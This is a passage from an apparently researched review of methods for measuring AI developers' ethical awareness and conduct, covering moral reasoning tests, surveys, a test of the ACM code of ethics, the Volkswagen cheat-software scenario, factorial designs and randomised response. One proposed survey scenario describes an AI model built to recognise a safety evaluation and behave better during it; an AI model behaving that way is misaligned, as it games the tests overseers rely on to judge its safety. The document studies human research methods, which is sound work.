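Some evidence suggests that recognition tests like the DIT predict conduct less well than tests in which people give their own reasons. Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues (2011), in *Moral Development and Recidivism*, combined 19 studies of reoffending, with 15,992 offenders. More mature moral reasoning went with less reoffending, and the correlation was 0.57 for tests that required people to produce reasons but only 0.16 for tests that required them to recognise reasons. Offenders differ greatly from software engineers, and the higher figure can't be based on many studies, since there were only 19 in total. Still,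 the gap is large, and it counts against Rest's case for recognition. In Wu and Liu's results, however, standardised tests had a stronger link than other measures to ethical behaviour but a weaker one to immoral behaviour, which is the opposite of what a company that mainly wants to prevent wrongdoing would prefer.

For AI practitioners the correlations are probably lower still. In mixed samples, education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in DIT scores. Most people on an AI team have degrees, so their scores will vary less than those of a group ranging from ninth graders to doctoral students, and this narrower range weakens correlations. Comparisons between extreme groups give bigger effects. Stams, Brugman and colleagues (2006) found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations below their peers on moral judgement, but an employer comparing two data scientists is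 looking at a much smaller difference.

DIT scores predict political opinions better than they predict conduct. They typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.60, and critics have argued that the test measures political ideology. Rest and colleagues reply that the scores predict views on civil liberties even after controlling for religious fundamentalism and self-described conservatism. They consider predicting such views one of the test's main benefits. A high score may therefore be better evidence of what a developer thinks about police use of face recognition than of whether she would write the software.

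In the meta-analysis *Do ethics matter?*, moral reasoning had an estimated correlation of 0.26 with organisational citizenship behaviour, which roughly means being helpful at work beyond what the job requires. This behaviour is useful but not necessarily ethical, since an engineer who volunteers to work weekends to finish an illegal tracking tool also shows it.

One way to improve prediction is to consider the action a respondent chooses as well as her reasoning. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development describes in *About the DIT* a "utilizer score", which reflects how well the considerations she ranks highest match that action. The idea is that reasoning should predict conduct better for people who let it determine their decisions. Measuring moral identity (how central being moral is to a person's sense of self) instead of reasoning may not help. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) found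 in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* that it predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures.

In *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests that use life-and-death dilemmas, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) rated the DIT as one of only two psychometrically sound measures. They did not call either a gold standard, because each covers too little of how people make moral decisions. Their assessment seems right for practitioners too. The DIT measures a preference for certain kinds of reasons fairly reliably, and that preference has a small but real connection to what people do.

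### Asking what could go wrong

An open question has the advantage that respondents must come up with the content themselves. Jantunen, Meyes and colleagues (2024), in *Researchers' Concerns on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, surveyed 33 AI researchers at ten universities in Finland and Germany, 18 of whom also develop AI systems. The participants read five short stories about fictional systems:

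- a self-driving car on a road shared with human drivers
- an algorithm that picks job candidates for interviews
- a pharmacy chatbot that doesn't make clear it isn't human
- a system that monitors a man with Alzheimer's disease in his home
- a film that uses a deepfake of its lead actress while she is in a coma

Jantunen and colleagues followed each story with the question "What could go wrong?" They avoided emphasising ethics so as not to steer the answers. Of a possible 165 answers, they received 161 that were usable. They sorted the concerns into 23 types, counting each type at most once per answer, and then grouped the types into three categories.

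| Category | Mentions | Most common concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical | 241 | Human rights (39), bias and unfairness (38) |
| Technical and design | 152 | Limited training data (41), inaccuracy (39) |
| Safety and security | 127 | Physical harm (47), privacy violations (34) |

That is 520 mentions, or about three per answer. Participants brought up physical harm even where the story didn't emphasise it. Thirteen answers about the pharmacy chatbot mentioned it, almost as many as the 15 that mentioned psychological harm. This surprised Jantunen and colleagues, though a pharmacy chatbot could obviously hurt someone by giving bad advice about medicines.

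Few participants worked on ethics. Sixteen of the 33 said they had spent a little of their research time on the societal impacts of AI, and nine had spent none. Jantunen and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are "well attuned" to the human and social effects of AI even without a particular focus on ethics.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that these researchers could name plausible harms when asked. Social and ethical concerns were mentioned most partly because the team defined that category broadly. It contains 11 of the 23 types of concern, including legal issues and negative effects on business, and averages 22 mentions per type, about the same as technical concerns and slightly fewer than safety concerns. The survey also had no comparison group. If 33 accountants had listed bias in hiring and crashes of self-driving cars about as often, the results would show how familiar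 these problems have become, and little about AI researchers in particular. Participants volunteered in response to an online or email invitation, which people with no interest in the subject probably ignored.

The larger problem is that the question helps the respondent notice concerns, because it avoids the word "ethics" but still implies that something could go wrong. She also faces no consequences for raising a far-fetched concern in the survey, so it makes sense to write down whatever comes to mind. In a project, a developer who stops to search for problems falls behind on her other work. Each concern she raises may mean a delay or an argument, so she has to decide which ones are serious enough to raise. Someone could therefore write an excellent answer about the invented recruitment algorithm but never think to compare men's and women's scores in her own.

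A poor answer to such a question is more informative than a good one. A developer who can't think of any harm from a recruitment algorithm when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted.

Ready-made statements reveal even more to respondents about the ethical issues in a case. *The Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)* (Borenstein, Drake and colleagues, 2008) presented a separate test for awareness of ethical issues. According to the Online Ethics Center, respondents read a case and rate statements about it from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

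A survey could better measure whether people notice ethical problems unprompted by starting with a neutral task. Researchers could describe the recruitment algorithm, ask what the team should work on next, and count how many people mention unfair treatment. They would then ask what could go wrong. People who mention unfairness only in the second answer know about the problem but didn't think of it without a prompt, so more teaching about bias might do little for them. The survey would still leave out the distractions of a real task, which researchers can include only by having engineers do one in an experiment.

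### Talking about invented cases with colleagues

A person may also notice a problem and keep quiet. A survey that people take alone can't detect this, since no boss or colleague is there to react. *Power and Play* (2024), by Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, is about what people feel free to say in a group, which the researchers call their "license to critique". They wanted to study discussions of AI ethics inside companies, but many teams were reluctant to give them access. Instead, they had teams discuss invented cases, then interviewed the members individually about how these discussions compared with those at work.

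Sixteen people in four existing groups took part. Twelve worked in three teams at two multinational companies, and the other four belonged to an activist collective concerned with policing and prison technology. All four groups had discussed AI ethics before, and one company team's job is to review products for ethical problems, so the participants were not typical developers.

Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game, also called *What Could Go Wrong?*. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players then add cards that name a type of user or an event, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts", and the group discusses what might happen. Fifteen of the 16 participants later gave individual interviews, averaging 34 minutes.

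The game got people to say things they normally kept to themselves. One company employee talked about worker exploitation and the monitoring software on staff laptops, but said she wouldn't feel comfortable raising these subjects with managers in the room. Another participant felt more at ease because "it's not going to impact my paycheck next month". In one team, the "random crashes" card led a man to reveal that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His colleagues also worked on physical systems and often discussed safety with him, but he had never told them.

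People often kept quiet at work even though nobody had told them to. Participants described some concerns as out of "scope", which let a team set a problem aside without denying it. Engineers might dismiss a harm as an "edge case". Discussions moved quickly to what a technical change could fix, which left little room to ask whether the company should build the product at all. Some people assumed that a specialist committee handled ethics. One woman had been told she was "too negative at work" and was trying to save her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Another, who wasn't an engineer, doubted herself when she disagreed with an engineer who had been there for 20 years.

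Managers didn't always have this effect. The ethics review team played with its manager present, and the other members said they could speak freely. But criticism is that team's job, so its members probably risk less by speaking up than a developer who criticises her own team's product.

Widder and colleagues doubt that what people say in such a game will change real products. Participants spoke freely because nothing depended on what they said, and they lose that protection when the discussion turns to their own work. One participant recalled from earlier ethics training, "The minute you start talking about their projects, you see a very different behavior". People in that training became defensive and stopped listing everything that could go wrong.

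This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. The researchers recorded the game but relied on participants' memories of work to compare the two, and they didn't follow the teams to see whether any project changed. A game with cards about locusts also encourages stranger ideas than a product review does, so some of the extra breadth may come from the cards rather than the absence of consequences. The study had 16 participants, most of them unusually interested in ethics, so it can show that such silences exist but not how common they are.

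An anonymous survey can show that practitioners recognise a concern, but not whether they would raise it at work. The woman who mentioned the laptop software might well list workplace surveillance as a concern on Jantunen's questionnaire, and a researcher would correctly record that she was aware of it, but she might never tell her manager. If many practitioners are like her, training them to recognise more harms would do little, because they already recognise harms that they don't feel able to raise.

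Widder and colleagues also see modest value in how the game showed people which coworkers shared their concerns, or, as one participant put it, "who my allies are in this fight". Someone who knows that two teammates agree with her may find it easier to object to a real product, but finding out whether anyone did would take a follow-up study.

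## Randomised experiments with scenarios

A survey or a card game can record practitioners' answers to an ethical problem but can't show what would change those answers. To find out, researchers can change one thing at random, such as whether respondents first read a code of ethics, and compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change probably caused the difference.

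### The ACM code experiment

The ACM updated its code of ethics in 2018, for the first time since 1992. It describes the code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara and colleagues ran their experiment that year because, as far as they knew, nobody had tested whether the code served that purpose.

McNamara and colleagues borrowed the design from business research. Cleek and Leonard (1998), in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, gave 150 business students a questionnaire with seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence the students' decisions. Four of McNamara and colleagues' 11 scenarios came from that study, including one that resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Six came from the programmers' forum, one for each group of posts, and the last was the Waymo-like scenario about taking data home.

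The 63 students were undergraduates in a third-year software engineering course who got extra credit for taking part. The researchers recruited the 105 professionals through the survey company Qualtrics for $4,000, or about $38 each. They asked for US developers with at least five years' experience, not for AI specialists, and most of the professionals were over 40. They discarded responses from people who typed nonsense or finished in less than a third of the median time.

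The group that saw the ACM's code contained 29 students and 49 professionals. The control group, which didn't see it, contained 34 students and 56 professionals. The two groups did not differ significantly on any item, whether students and professionals were analysed together or separately.

One possible explanation is that people in the first group didn't read the code. The questionnaire contained a short version, and the full text opened in a separate browser tab. For the students, the researchers logged clicks and reading time. They repeated the analysis without two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the company description, and still found no difference. They didn't track the professionals, for privacy reasons, so they can't rule out that some of them skipped the code.

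In another respect, the setting made the code more likely to influence respondents, because they imagined that they had just joined the company. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment about using AI at a consulting firm, also asks respondents to imagine being new hires, on the grounds that people follow norms most when they are uncertain.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

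A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest gap that a study can detect with 80% power is roughly

2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the share of people who choose a given answer. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 49 and 56 professionals and an evenly split question, the result is 2.8 × √(0.25 × 0.0383), or about 27 percentage points. For the students it is about 35 points.

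Few people would expect a page of principles to change answers that much. The next table gives the chance of detecting smaller and larger effects among the professionals. The last column uses the threshold that the lowest of 11 p-values must meet if no other item shows an effect.

| True gap between groups | Chance of detection, one test | Chance of detection, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 18% | 3% |
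| 20 points | 53% | 21% |
| 30 points | 87% | 59% |
| 40 points | 98% | 89% |

If the code changed the answers of one professional in ten, the experiment would probably have missed the effect. Reliably detecting an effect of that size on a single item would take nearly 400 people per group.

The largest gap among the professionals was on one of the items about intellectual property. Of those who saw the code, 35 of 49 (71%) chose the first action, compared with 28 of 56 (50%) in the control group. Taken alone, this 21-point difference has a p-value of about .02, which most researchers would call significant.

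But it was one of 11 tests. If the code had no effect, the chance that at least one item would produce a p-value this low is about 23%, treating the items as independent. McNamara and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the lowest with .05/11 (about .0045), the second lowest with twice that, and so on. A p-value of .02 can still pass if enough other items have low ones too. Here the second lowest, calculated from the published counts, is slightly above .05, the highest threshold, so no item passes. The students' answers to the same item show no sign of an effect either. Of those who saw the code, 13 of 29 (45%) chose the first action, compared with 16 of 34 (47%) of those who didn't.

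Comparing the professionals' total scores would have made better use of the same data, but it requires an answer key, which the experiment didn't have. If the code made the better answer 10 percentage points more likely on every item, each professional would give 1.1 more good answers out of 11 on average. A comparison of total scores would detect this about 90% of the time if a person's answers were unrelated to one another, and somewhat less often if they were related.

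The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members had read about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general reminder about ethics. If both texts made people more careful by the same amount, the groups would look identical. A third group that read only about the company's products would have helped, though answering 11 questions about ethical problems would still have reminded them of ethics.

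McNamara and colleagues wrote that they found "no evidence" that the code of ethics influenced decisions, and that more participants might yield significant results. Their university, NC State, made a stronger claim in the title of its press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) generalises from the experiment to claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. McNamara and colleagues' wording is the most accurate, because their data make a very large effect of the code unlikely but leave a modest one possible. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a bigger sample.

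Correlational evidence from workplaces is also discouraging for professional codes. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) found less perceived wrongdoing in organisations that had their own code, but no such link for the codes of professional bodies. Neither kind of code was associated with more reporting of misconduct. The organisations' own codes may not be the cause of the difference, since organisations that write codes probably differ from others in many ways. A company can dismiss people for breaking its rules, though, so a null result for the ACM's code may not apply to an employer's code.

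### Students who remembered Volkswagen

In one scenario from the business study, respondents say whether they would create software that evades a test. Volkswagen had done this with some of its diesel cars, which kept their pollution within legal limits only when they detected an inspection. According to McNamara and colleagues, the company's software engineers had raised concerns with management but didn't take them to the authorities.

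After the questionnaire, respondents could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students and one professional mentioned the "Dieselgate" scandal. None of those students had said they would build the cheat software, and the students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build it (p = .013).

The published counts label the two actions only as A and B, but the cheat software must be A. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal chose to build the cheat software, yet at least three of them must have chosen B, because 47 students chose B and only 44 had not mentioned the scandal.

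| Group | Would build the cheat software | Unsure | Chose the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ACM code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students, control | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals, ACM code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals, control | 21 | 3 | 32 |

In total, 12 of the 63 students (19%) and 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) said they would build the software. McNamara and colleagues don't comment on the professionals' figure, which is surprisingly high. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain it, because only 11 of the same 105 professionals said they would take the company's data home. Respondents also have little reason to make themselves look worse than they are, so an admission like this is more informative than a virtuous answer. But it is still a stated choice about a short description, and some respondents may not have seen the software as fraud.

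Seeing the code made no clear difference here. Among professionals, 43% of those who saw the code were willing to build the software, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 13 percentage points lower to 24 points higher among those who saw the code, so the data are compatible with a useful reduction in willingness, no effect, or a harmful increase.

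McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their decisions to infamous cases might work better than a code of ethics. Dharun Anandayuvaraj, who reviewed the study in 2022, took up the idea and pointed out that there will be plenty of such cases to teach, but noted that the sample was very small. Even so, chance alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. If mentioning the scandal were unrelated to the answer, the probability that all 12 willing students would be among the 44 who didn't mention it would be about 0.8%.

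The main problem is that the researchers didn't randomise who recognised the story. Students who follow technology news may also care more about how companies use software, and would have refused anyway. Students who read the scenario attentively may have been more likely to notice both the resemblance and the ethical problem. Respondents reported whether they recognised the story after they had answered, so their answers may also have affected what they reported. A student who had just agreed to build the software had some reason not to say she recognised it from a scandal.

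Participants may also know a story without mentioning it. It is hard to believe that only one of 105 American developers, most of them over 40, had heard of Volkswagen's cheating. More likely, professionals doing a paid survey didn't bother to type it in, or didn't connect it with the scenario. If they didn't make the connection, then knowing the story wasn't enough for them to apply it to the scenario.

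A randomised version would be simple to run. Half the respondents would read a short account of the Volkswagen case, including what happened to the engineers, and the other half would read about an unrelated business failure. Everyone would then answer a scenario with the same structure as the Volkswagen case but different details, such as one in which an AI company wants its model to recognise a safety evaluation and behave better during it. If the first group refused more often, the difference could be attributed to the Volkswagen account.

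### Telling programmers that bias is their job

McNamara and colleagues mention an earlier study of information systems employees, in which codes of conduct did little to prevent computer misuse and denial of responsibility mattered more. A later experiment, *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024), manipulated responsibility directly by randomly assigning 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two texts about AI.

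According to one text, leading experts agree that a programmer's main role is technical and that preventing bias is the responsibility of specialised teams, companies and governments. According to the other, they agree that the role is both technical and ethical, and that programmers share the duty to prevent bias. Participants then rated nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

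The average was 5.36 after the text that assigned responsibility and 4.72 after the one that denied it, a difference the researchers reported as 0.39 standard deviations. Nearly all of this difference came from participants who, on a separate four-item scale, were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. Their average was 5.02 after the first text and 3.71 after the second. Among the more egalitarian half, the averages were 5.70 and 5.61.

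Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that a sense of responsibility "significantly boosts" the intention to correct bias. The experiment can't establish that, because every participant read one of the two texts before taking the survey. The first text may have raised intentions, the second, which denied responsibility, may have lowered them, or both. The practical advice depends on which happened. If the second text caused the difference, companies should mainly stop telling programmers that fairness is another department's problem, and a training course on responsibility might add little.

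The outcome measure also closely resembles the treatment. Participants read that experts want programmers to combat bias, and a minute later rated whether they would do so. Some may simply have repeated the message or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A scenario in which combating bias had a downside, such as when a biased model is due for release the next day, would have been a harder test. Participants also answered the inequality scale after reading the text, which could have influenced those answers.

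Still, the two experiments differ too much in sensitivity to show that responsibility works and codes don't. An effect of 0.39 standard deviations corresponds to about 19 or 20 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. With McNamara and colleagues' sample of professionals, a test on a single item would have detected a difference of that size only about half the time, before any correction. Román Almánzar and colleagues had more participants and used a scale with nine statements, which picks up smaller shifts than a forced choice.

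### Planning features for a shopping mall

Experimenters can also hide the ethical question inside an ordinary task. In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* (Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024), 79 computer science undergraduates at Dalhousie University in Canada planned software for an invented shopping mall with digital displays and facial recognition. They received 27 "user stories", the one-sentence feature descriptions that software teams use to plan their work, and rated each from 1 (don't implement) to 4 (high priority). In one story, a store owner wants to track where shoppers go after leaving the shop. In another, a mall manager wants the system to identify people in distress so that staff can help.

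The team sorted the stories beforehand into nine that would benefit social justice, nine that would harm it and nine neutral ones. Six people from different cultural backgrounds classified every story, and the team revised or replaced disputed stories until all six agreed on all 27. The resulting classification is a kind of answer key, but it is easier to defend than a ranking of four answers because it only requires judging whether a feature is good or bad for society. Ayoola and colleagues acknowledge that this process removed the cases that were hard to classify.

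Chance decided whether students also received personas (profiles of fictional users, with pictures and personal details), a map of the people the project would affect, both, or neither. The harmful features got these average priorities:

| Materials | Students | Average priority of harmful features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 2.46 |
| Map | 19 | 2.30 |
| Personas | 16 | 1.98 |
| Both | 24 | 2.15 |

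Personas alone reduced the odds of a higher priority by 58% compared with using neither tool (p = .009). The map had no significant effect, and neither tool significantly changed the priority of beneficial features.

The weaker result for students who got both tools raises some doubt. Judging from the published coefficients, adding personas reduced the odds by only about 27% among students who already had the map. A rough average of the two comparisons gives a reduction of about 45%, which would still be statistically significant. This is probably a better estimate than the 58% because it uses all 79 students, not just 36. The sample was smaller than the 104 the team had planned.

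Students who received personas or a map also received instructions to consider how features would affect the people described, but the control group did not. The instructions could in principle explain the result, but then the map should have worked about as well as the personas.

The task comes closer than a typical ethics scenario to testing whether people notice a problem. The students didn't know the specific purpose of the study, and nobody asked them whether tracking shoppers was wrong. Students without either tool rated the harmful features, on average, about midway between low and medium priority. Even the group with personas averaged "low priority", not "don't implement". Nobody was going to build the system, so these are still stated choices, and the participants were students working for 2% of a course grade.

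### How a factorial survey works

The experiments so far gave everyone the same scenarios and varied what people read or received before answering, whereas a factorial survey varies the scenarios themselves.

Take an invented case. A developer works on an AI model that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation. She has found that it wrongly flags people with foreign names more often than others, and the release is due tomorrow. The researchers vary three features:

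- Her manager has ordered her to release it, or has left the decision to her.
- The model will wrongly flag about 2,000 people a year, or about 20.
- Her contract comes up for renewal next month, or she has a permanent job.

That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Respondents read several of them in random order and rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to release the model as it is. Suppose the average ratings come out like this:

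| Manager's order | People harmed | Job at risk | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20 | No | 30 |
| No | 20 | Yes | 38 |
| No | 2,000 | No | 14 |
| No | 2,000 | Yes | 22 |
| Yes | 20 | No | 54 |
| Yes | 20 | Yes | 62 |
| Yes | 2,000 | No | 26 |
| Yes | 2,000 | Yes | 34 |

The average rating is 44 for the four versions with the order and 26 for the four without it. The other features are balanced across the two sets, so the 18-point difference is the effect of the order. By the same calculation, the larger harm lowers the rating by 22 points and the risk to the job raises it by 8.

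A regression does this in one step. It codes each feature as 1 if present and 0 if not, and finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Here they are:

rating = 30 + 24 × order − 16 × large harm + 8 × job risk − 12 × (order × large harm)

The last term, an interaction, means that an order adds 24 points when the harm is small but only 12 when it is large. With real data, the regression would also account for some respondents giving higher ratings overall than others, and would include a margin of error for each weight.

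The weights can reveal influences that people wouldn't report. If asked directly whether a manager's order would make them release a biased model, many developers will say no, some of them sincerely. In the invented data, the same people's ratings rise by 18 points on average when the scenario includes the order. The tendency to give flattering answers may lower all eight ratings, but if it lowers them equally, the differences between them stay the same.

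The weights depend on the levels the researchers choose. The harm matters more than the order in this example partly because 2,000 is a hundred times 20. If the researchers had compared 20 people with 40, the harm would probably have seemed unimportant, so it makes no sense to say in general that developers care more about harm than about orders.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) uses a larger design of this kind to study the use of AI for tasks at work. It combines four types of task with three two-level features, giving 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions with AI, plus four without it. Each participant read eight of the 32. With 100 participants, each version would get only about 25 ratings, but each level of a feature would get about 400. Icons and highlighting helped participants see what differed between versions. This makes the ratings more precise, but participants don't have to notice the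 differences for themselves.

Interactions are often the most interesting result. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 727 people judged whether writers should disclose their use of AI. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, disclosure seemed more necessary to people judging as readers but less necessary to those judging as writers. Averaging over both groups would have hidden most of this effect. The writer's effort made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected it to.

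People who rate several versions in a row can work out what the researchers are varying. A respondent who sees the manager's order appear and disappear may decide that it shouldn't matter and keep her ratings the same. Giving each person a single version avoids this but requires many more people. *Would I regret being different?* showed each participant one version, in which either a superior or colleagues set the norm for whether to consult an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants then learned that clients disliked the resulting work and rated how much they would regret their choice. A similar design could test whether developers follow a manager's example even without an order.

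A factorial survey could also test codes of ethics more fairly than the 2018 experiment did. Only some versions of the benefits scenario would mention that the company's code forbids releasing a model with a known bias. Respondents would then react to a specific rule when it applies, instead of to a whole document they had read several scenarios earlier. If 105 professionals rated eight versions each, and their ratings typically differed from the regression's predictions by 20 points on the 100-point scale, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 4 points, as long as the rule affected most people similarly.

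Experiments like this with developers or AI engineers seem to be rare. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here are about using AI, not building it. *Advancing Evidence-Based Social Sustainability in Software Engineering* (2026) says it is "nearly impossible" to recruit a reasonable number of professionals for laboratory studies because funders rarely pay for sufficient incentives. It suggests combining undergraduates, graduate students and a smaller number of professionals in one experiment, and randomly assigning conditions within each group.

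That is an obstacle for studies in which engineers spend hours on a task, such as experiments that remind some of them about bias before they write real code, but much less of one for studies that use online scenarios. Román Almánzar and colleagues paid their programmers £6 an hour for a five-minute survey, or about £130 for all 263 of them, before any fees. At that rate, paying the nearly 800 people needed to detect a 10-point effect of the ACM's code would cost about £400, though the researchers would have to check that the people who signed up as programmers were in fact programmers.

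## Why answers can mislead, and how questionnaires correct for it

Respondents' wish to look good may bias a factorial survey only slightly, because the survey only compares ratings with each other, but a survey that reports how many developers would refuse an unethical request lacks this protection. Even if every respondent is honest, the result can depend on what the scenario leaves out, the number and order of the questions, and who agreed to answer.

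### Social desirability bias

According to *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability*, social desirability bias arises only when respondents want approval, lack privacy, and have a clear idea of which answer others would approve of. Questionnaires about ethics nearly always meet the last condition, since most developers know they shouldn't hide a fault from a client. Researchers therefore mostly try to give respondents more privacy.

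People tend to answer more honestly when there is no interviewer. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) cites a study that checked university alumni's answers against their grade records. False denials of poor performance were most common when an interviewer phoned, though they remained common online. Programming students showed a similar reluctance in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025). About a third of those who had generated code with AI admitted plagiarism in an anonymous survey, but only one of the 15 who had the chance to be interviewed accepted.

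Anonymity may not stop people from overstating how ethically they behave. In *The Social Desirability Response Bias in Ethics Research* (2013, first published in 1991), Randall and Fernandes asked 348 management students whether they had done ten unethical things, such as exchanging answers during an exam. The students left unsigned questionnaires in a public drop box. They also rated statements such as "I have never dropped litter on the street", which measure impression management, or deliberate attempts to look good. Students who scored higher on impression management tended to report more ethical conduct (a correlation of 0.53). Reported conduct correlated more strongly, at 0.68, with how desirable the students considered such conduct.

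Randall and Fernandes conclude that their results raise serious questions about self-reports in ethics research. But the correlations could also arise without misreporting, because some people really don't litter or cheat, and people who disapprove of cheating probably do less of it. The questionnaire provides a better test of misreporting, because it mixed ten invented items, including a film called *Katherine's Mistake*, with real films and products. Students who claimed to know more of the invented items did not report more ethical conduct (a correlation of −0.07). This suggests that a general readiness to make false claims explains little of the correlations. Randall and Fernandes attribute them mostly to real differences between people and only partly to bias.

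The usual correction for social desirability bias is to include an impression management scale and adjust the results for it, but few researchers do this. Randall and Fernandes cite a 1990 review in which only one of 96 empirical articles on business ethics had tried to assess the bias. *The importance and efficacy of controlling for social desirability response bias* (Bernardi and Nash, 2023) found a direct control in under 5% of survey research on accounting and ethics. In its own sample of 365 business majors, leaving out the scale changed the statistical significance of other variables.

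Adjusting can also hide real differences. If developers who never litter also test their models more carefully, the adjustment will remove some of that difference along with the bias, so it makes sense to report both adjusted and unadjusted results.

Social desirability bias matters most when researchers compare groups that differ in how much they want to look good. *Associations between Hofstede's cultural constructs and social desirability response bias* covers 1,537 students in 12 countries. Women scored higher than men on impression management overall and in seven of the countries, and the bias was weaker in more individualistic countries. If a survey finds that female developers, or developers in a particular country, give more ethical answers, some of the difference may come from how they present themselves.

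### Asking about colleagues

Researchers can also ask a developer whether her colleagues would release a biased model. She loses nothing by saying yes, so she has less reason to give a flattering answer. If she answers by imagining what she would do herself, she may reveal something she wouldn't have admitted.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI tools and the average student's. About 60% said that they used AI tools, while about 90% said that the average student did. According to the Hechinger Report, the researchers say that students may be ashamed of their own use, or may overestimate other people's because AI is so visible on campus.

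The 30-point gap could also arise if every respondent answered truthfully. If 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and every respondent could correctly say so. The gap therefore does not estimate how many students lied. Their answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Imas said that the median estimate for other people was four to five days a week, while the most common answer about oneself was zero to one.

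*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by asking students at a liberal arts college what percentage of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. The average estimate was 64.5%, and 62.0% of students said they used it at least occasionally. The questions aren't quite equivalent, but the gap between peer estimates and self-reports nearly disappears. Groups that used AI more also estimated higher use among their peers, perhaps because students judge from the people around them.

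Developers probably know less about colleagues' misconduct than students know about classmates' use of AI, because they rarely see a colleague decide to ignore a bias. Cynicism from one bad product launch, or from distrust of managers, may lead a developer to say that everyone would release the biased model. Researchers could test for this by asking several members of the same team to estimate how many of their teammates would release it. If they know how their colleagues behave, their estimates should be similar. Estimates ranging from 10% to 90% would mostly reflect differences among the respondents.

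### Randomised response

In randomised response, people answer about themselves, but chance determines some of the answers. Suppose researchers ask 400 developers whether they have ever released a model that they knew was biased. Each developer rolls a die and answers "yes" on a 1, "no" on a 6, and truthfully on any other roll. Nobody else sees the die, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the developer released such a model.

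The researchers can still estimate the overall rate, because they know how often the die forces each answer:

share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × true rate

If 40% say yes, the estimated true rate is (0.40 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 35%.

This protection reduces precision. The 40% has a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by 4/6 to get the estimated rate raises the standard error to 3.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 42%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the interval would be 30% to 40%. Randomised response would need about 950 people to match that.

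A larger problem is that the die protects people only partly. In this example, 73% of those who say "yes" have released a biased model, compared with 35% of all respondents. An innocent developer who rolls a 1 may therefore refuse to say "yes" because it would make her look guilty. If everyone who rolled a 1 said "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers would fall to 23% and the estimate to 10%. The estimate would always be 25 points too low, so it would be negative for any true rate below 25%.

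In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, Vosgerau and colleagues (2018) report nine experiments in which randomized response often gave lower or less accurate estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. They traced the problem to respondents' fear that others would read innocent answers as admissions. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers framed it that way.

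Höglinger and Jann tested the method against actual cheating, using 6,152 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. Some privately predicted the roll of a digital die and earned $2 if they reported a correct prediction. Chance alone would make one in six correct, and the excess showed that about 25% had cheated. The researchers then asked these participants whether they had reported honestly. Direct questions and randomised response with forced answers both produced cheating estimates below 5%. Only about 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and forced answers did no better.

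A newer variant, the crosswise model, gave the estimate closest to the truth, just over 15%, but slightly more than half of that came from honest players wrongly counted as cheaters. In this model, respondents see the sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday falls in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same. It detected fewer than 30% of the cheaters and misclassified about 11% of the honest players, who made up three quarters of the group.

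In most evaluations of such methods, researchers would have missed this error because they assume that a higher rate of admitted misconduct is closer to the truth. Höglinger and Jann could test that assumption because they knew how much cheating had occurred. But their setting may not be typical. They cite an older meta-analysis, mostly of face-to-face and paper studies, in which randomised response gave more valid answers on average than direct questions.

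### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a mobile app" and "I have changed jobs in the past two years". The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement, "I have released a model that I knew was biased". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

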